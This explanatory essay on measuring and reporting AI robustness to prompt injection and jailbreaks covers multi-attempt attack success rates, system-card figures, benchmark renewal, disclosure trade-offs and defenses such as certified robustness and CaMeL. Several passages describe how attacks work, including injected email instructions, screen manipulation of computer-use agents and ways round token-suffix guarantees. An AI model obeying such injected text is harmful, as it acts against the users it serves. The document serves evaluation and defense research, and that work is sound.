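Private scoring and conversion both usually produce a single ASR, which doesn't show what happens when an attacker keeps trying. If one attempt in scenario $i$ succeeds with probability $p_i$, and attempts are independent, the share of $m$ scenarios that an attacker wins within $K$ attempts is on average

$$\text{ASR}(K)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left[1-(1-p_i)^K\right].$$

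Two models with the same ASR for one attempt can have very different ASRs after 50. Suppose the first has a 10% chance of failing on each independent attempt in every scenario, while the second always fails in a tenth of scenarios and never in the rest. Both have an ASR of 10% for one attempt. After 50 attempts per scenario, the attacker has succeeded in about 99.5% of scenarios against the first model and still only 10% against the second.

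Some developers report results for repeated attempts in their *system cards*, the documents they publish with new models. According to VentureBeat, a technology news site, Anthropic's February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 breaks down prompt-injection results by setting, number of attempts and safeguards. When the model operated a computer through its screen with extended reasoning, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. After 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed.

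As in CAISI's test of repeated attempts, the failures that remained after so many tries must come mostly from scenarios that are much harder to attack than the rest. Nobody could have inferred this from the single-attempt figure.

These figures are easy to misread when others repeat them. Digital Applied (2026), a marketing agency's summary of the June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5, gives an adaptive-attack success rate of 0.41% in coding, compared with 2.09% for Opus 4.8, with 200 attempts per scenario. If 0.41% is the share of scenarios in which any of the 200 attempts worked, the model is very robust. If it is the share of individual attempts that worked, and every attempt had the same independent chance, an attacker would have a 56% chance of succeeding at least once in 200 attempts.

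A robustness report also needs to state which safeguards were in place during testing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model matched or outperformed Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test in the card. Anthropic tested agents in coding and computer-use settings without the extra safeguards it applies in its products, so those results describe the model more than the product.

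Developers can also report scores from tests that someone else designed. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a prompt-injection benchmark from Gray Swan. An outside benchmark makes it harder for a developer to pick convenient attacks, although the developer can still choose which results to report.

Although testing many attempts takes more work than testing one, a useful report would include the attack success rate after 1, 10 and 100 attempts, and whether the attacker could change the attack between attempts.

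### Replacing old attacks

Renewing the attacks regularly reduces the error that arises as they age, and makes training on leaked attacks less useful. The Arena's organisers and CAISI both favour doing this. Google DeepMind's tests showed that the Arena's existing attacks now rarely succeed against recent Gemini models. Those models may be more robust in general, or their developers may have trained on attacks from the Arena.

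Replacing the attacks makes it harder to measure progress. In version 0.5 of the MLCommons benchmark, jailbreaks raised the unsafe-response rate by 19.8 percentage points, compared with 7.57 in version 1.0. Maple, Yucel and colleagues say the smaller increase isn't direct evidence that models have become safer, because the models, requests, attacks and judge changed between versions.

Benchmark makers can keep results comparable across years by running a few old models on the new attacks. Suppose an old model had an ASR of 10% on last year's attacks. If this year's attacks have an ASR of 25% against that model and 15% against a new one, the new model is clearly better against them, even though its ASR is higher than the old model's was last year. This takes some extra testing and works only while the old model is still available.

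The makers can then publish the retired attacks so researchers can check the earlier results. This may be fairly safe for closed models, because their developers can replace them for everyone. It is riskier for open-weight models, because people can keep running old copies for years and no developer can fix those copies.

### Announcing an attack without its method

Sometimes an attack is so serious that publishing even its summary scores seems dangerous. Cryptographers have faced this problem for decades. In a joint statement published by Anthropic (2026) on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government first. They named no algorithm and are withholding their methods and the exact timing of the discoveries.

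People can act on the announcement without knowing how the attacks work. The companies say the weaknesses don't affect the newer US post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics, and they are moving their own systems to those standards by mid-2027. Someone who announces a private attack on an AI agent could similarly tell users which of the agent's tools to switch off.

The lack of detail also caused confusion. On 2 December, three US agencies said there was no immediate and widespread threat, while the National Security Agency, one of the three, called the discoveries "a significant threat" in a separate notice. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) notes that Reuters couldn't immediately reconcile the two. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), written for Axios, reports that the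 conflicting warnings unsettled markets.

Anthropic had been more open in July about two other attacks. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes one on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and one on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected any system in use, so publishing them put nobody at immediate risk.

Outsiders could easily check the HAWK attack. The blog post *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) explains that the attack runs in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, so anyone with the code can see whether it recovers keys. The AES result is harder to verify because it only speeds up an attack. Outsiders have no way to check the December findings.

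The owner of a private attack on AI agents can give an auditor some proof of how often it works without revealing its text. The auditor writes 20 new scenarios, each with a different secret for the agent to protect, and the owner uses the attack to try to extract the secrets. If the owner recovers 12, the success rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 36% to 81%. Whoever runs the model would still see the text, so the owner has to trust them.

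IBM did not disclose even the existence of one attack it knew about when it designed the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a 1970s cipher that the US government made a national standard. By 1974 the designers knew about *differential cryptanalysis*, which recovers a key by studying how small differences between messages affect their encrypted versions. They built DES to resist this attack but, after discussions with the National Security Agency, kept both the attack and the reasons for their design secret.

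Eli Biham and Adi Shamir rediscovered differential cryptanalysis and published it around 1990. Don Coppersmith, one of the IBM designers, confirmed in 1994 that his team had known about it all along.

Keeping the attack secret did little harm to DES users, since the cipher already resisted it. But critics spent years wondering whether the cipher's unexplained design hid a back door, and designers elsewhere didn't know what to defend against. Biham and Shamir used the attack to break FEAL-8, a cipher from the Japanese telephone company NTT. An AI developer that finds a strong attack, fixes its own model and tells nobody also leaves other developers not knowing what to defend against.

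IBM's secret lasted about 16 years. Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses within months of each other, which suggests that a similar secret may not last nearly as long today. Their statement cites cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

### Guarantees that need no list of attacks

A proof that no attack of a certain kind can succeed makes a list of such attacks unnecessary. *Certified robustness* is a proof of this sort for a particular input and a limited set of changes to it. The best-known method for images is *randomized smoothing*, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter developed in 2019. It adds random noise to many copies of a picture, classifies each copy and takes the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the top answer wins with probability at least $p$ (more than one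 half), no change smaller than

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the result. $\Phi^{-1}$ turns a probability into the matching number of standard deviations on a bell curve. With σ = 0.5 and $p$ = 0.9, $R$ is 0.64. The tester estimates $p$ by sampling, so the guarantee comes with a small, known chance of error.

On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers for 49% of images against changes of size up to 0.5. Spread evenly over a typical image of 224 by 224 pixels, a change of 0.5 would alter each colour value by only about a third of one step on the usual scale of 0 to 255. The certificate doesn't cover an attacker who rotates the picture or puts a sticker on the object.

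Text is harder, because a small change in wording can reverse its meaning and a complete rewrite can preserve it. In 2023, Kumar and colleagues proposed a guarantee for the narrow case in which the attacker adds a limited number of tokens (words or pieces of words) to the end of a harmful request. For a limit of 20, the defense runs a safety filter on the full prompt and on 20 shortened versions, each with one more token removed from the end. One of these 21 versions must be the original request, so the attack can't get through if the filter flags that request.

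An attacker can escape this guarantee by rewording the request or adding 21 tokens. The defense also causes more false alarms. If the filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless texts, checking 21 versions of each could raise that rate to as much as 21%.

Restricting what an agent can do is a more practical way to address prompt injection. After seeing the same attacks work across many models, Dziemian and colleagues called for designs that keep untrusted text from controlling an agent's actions. Debenedetti and colleagues built such a system, CaMeL, in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). One language model reads only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A second model reads emails and web pages but can't use tools. Separate software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and blocks actions that break a security policy.

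CaMeL protects an agent's choice of actions better than the accuracy of what the agent tells the user. For example, a user might ask it to find urgent emails when one email contains an instruction to mark another as read. That instruction can't add a step to the program, however it is worded. But if the second model reads all the emails together, the malicious email might still cause it to leave something out of the summary.

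With these protections, the system completed 77% of the tasks in the AgentDojo benchmark, compared with 84% without them. Someone also has to write the security policies, and if a policy requires users to approve too many actions, they may get used to clicking "yes" without reading.

Agents that operate a computer through its screen lose more performance, because they normally need to look at the screen before choosing each step. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), Foerster and colleagues had the agent plan all its possible steps in advance, and it kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models. An attacker could still steer the agent down an unintended branch of its plan by altering what appeared on the screen, so the system needed further protections.

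None of this helps much against jailbreaks, because the attacker is the person giving the trusted instructions. A developer who relies on a guarantee should report which attacks it covers, how many ordinary tasks the system still completes, and the results of tests on everything outside the guarantee.

### For and against publishing every attack

Publishing every attack would remove the filter's error and let anyone check a benchmark's results. Outsiders could rerun b3's ranking or find out why the MLCommons judge's error rates don't fit its main results. Researchers without connections to a large company could test defenses on strong attacks and train models to resist them. For these reasons, JailbreakBench requires anyone who submits results to make their attack texts public.

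Supporters can also argue that secrecy does little to stop skilled attackers. The Arena's participants found thousands of successful attacks in three weeks, so a capable group could probably build its own collection. Withholding the texts may mainly hinder defenders, who have less reason to spend weeks looking for attacks.

But a few people did most of that work, and someone with no talent for writing attacks could copy the contest's most widely effective template and use it the same day. Publication can't be undone, so Maple, Yucel and colleagues base their decisions on the worst realistic harm instead of the typical one.

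Publishing everything can also make scores less reliable. Developers can train on the attacks, and if the judge is public too, they can tune their models to satisfy it. Shah and colleagues' experiments show that such training sometimes gives real protection and sometimes hardly any, even when scores on fixed attacks are similar. A public benchmark would need fresh private attacks to tell these cases apart.

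The balance depends on who still uses the models an attack works on. The Arena's attacks rarely work on recent Gemini models, so publishing them would probably put few users of those models at risk and would let researchers check the transfer results. But the same attacks worked 53% of the time on Qwen3 VL 235B, an open-weight model that people can keep running indefinitely.
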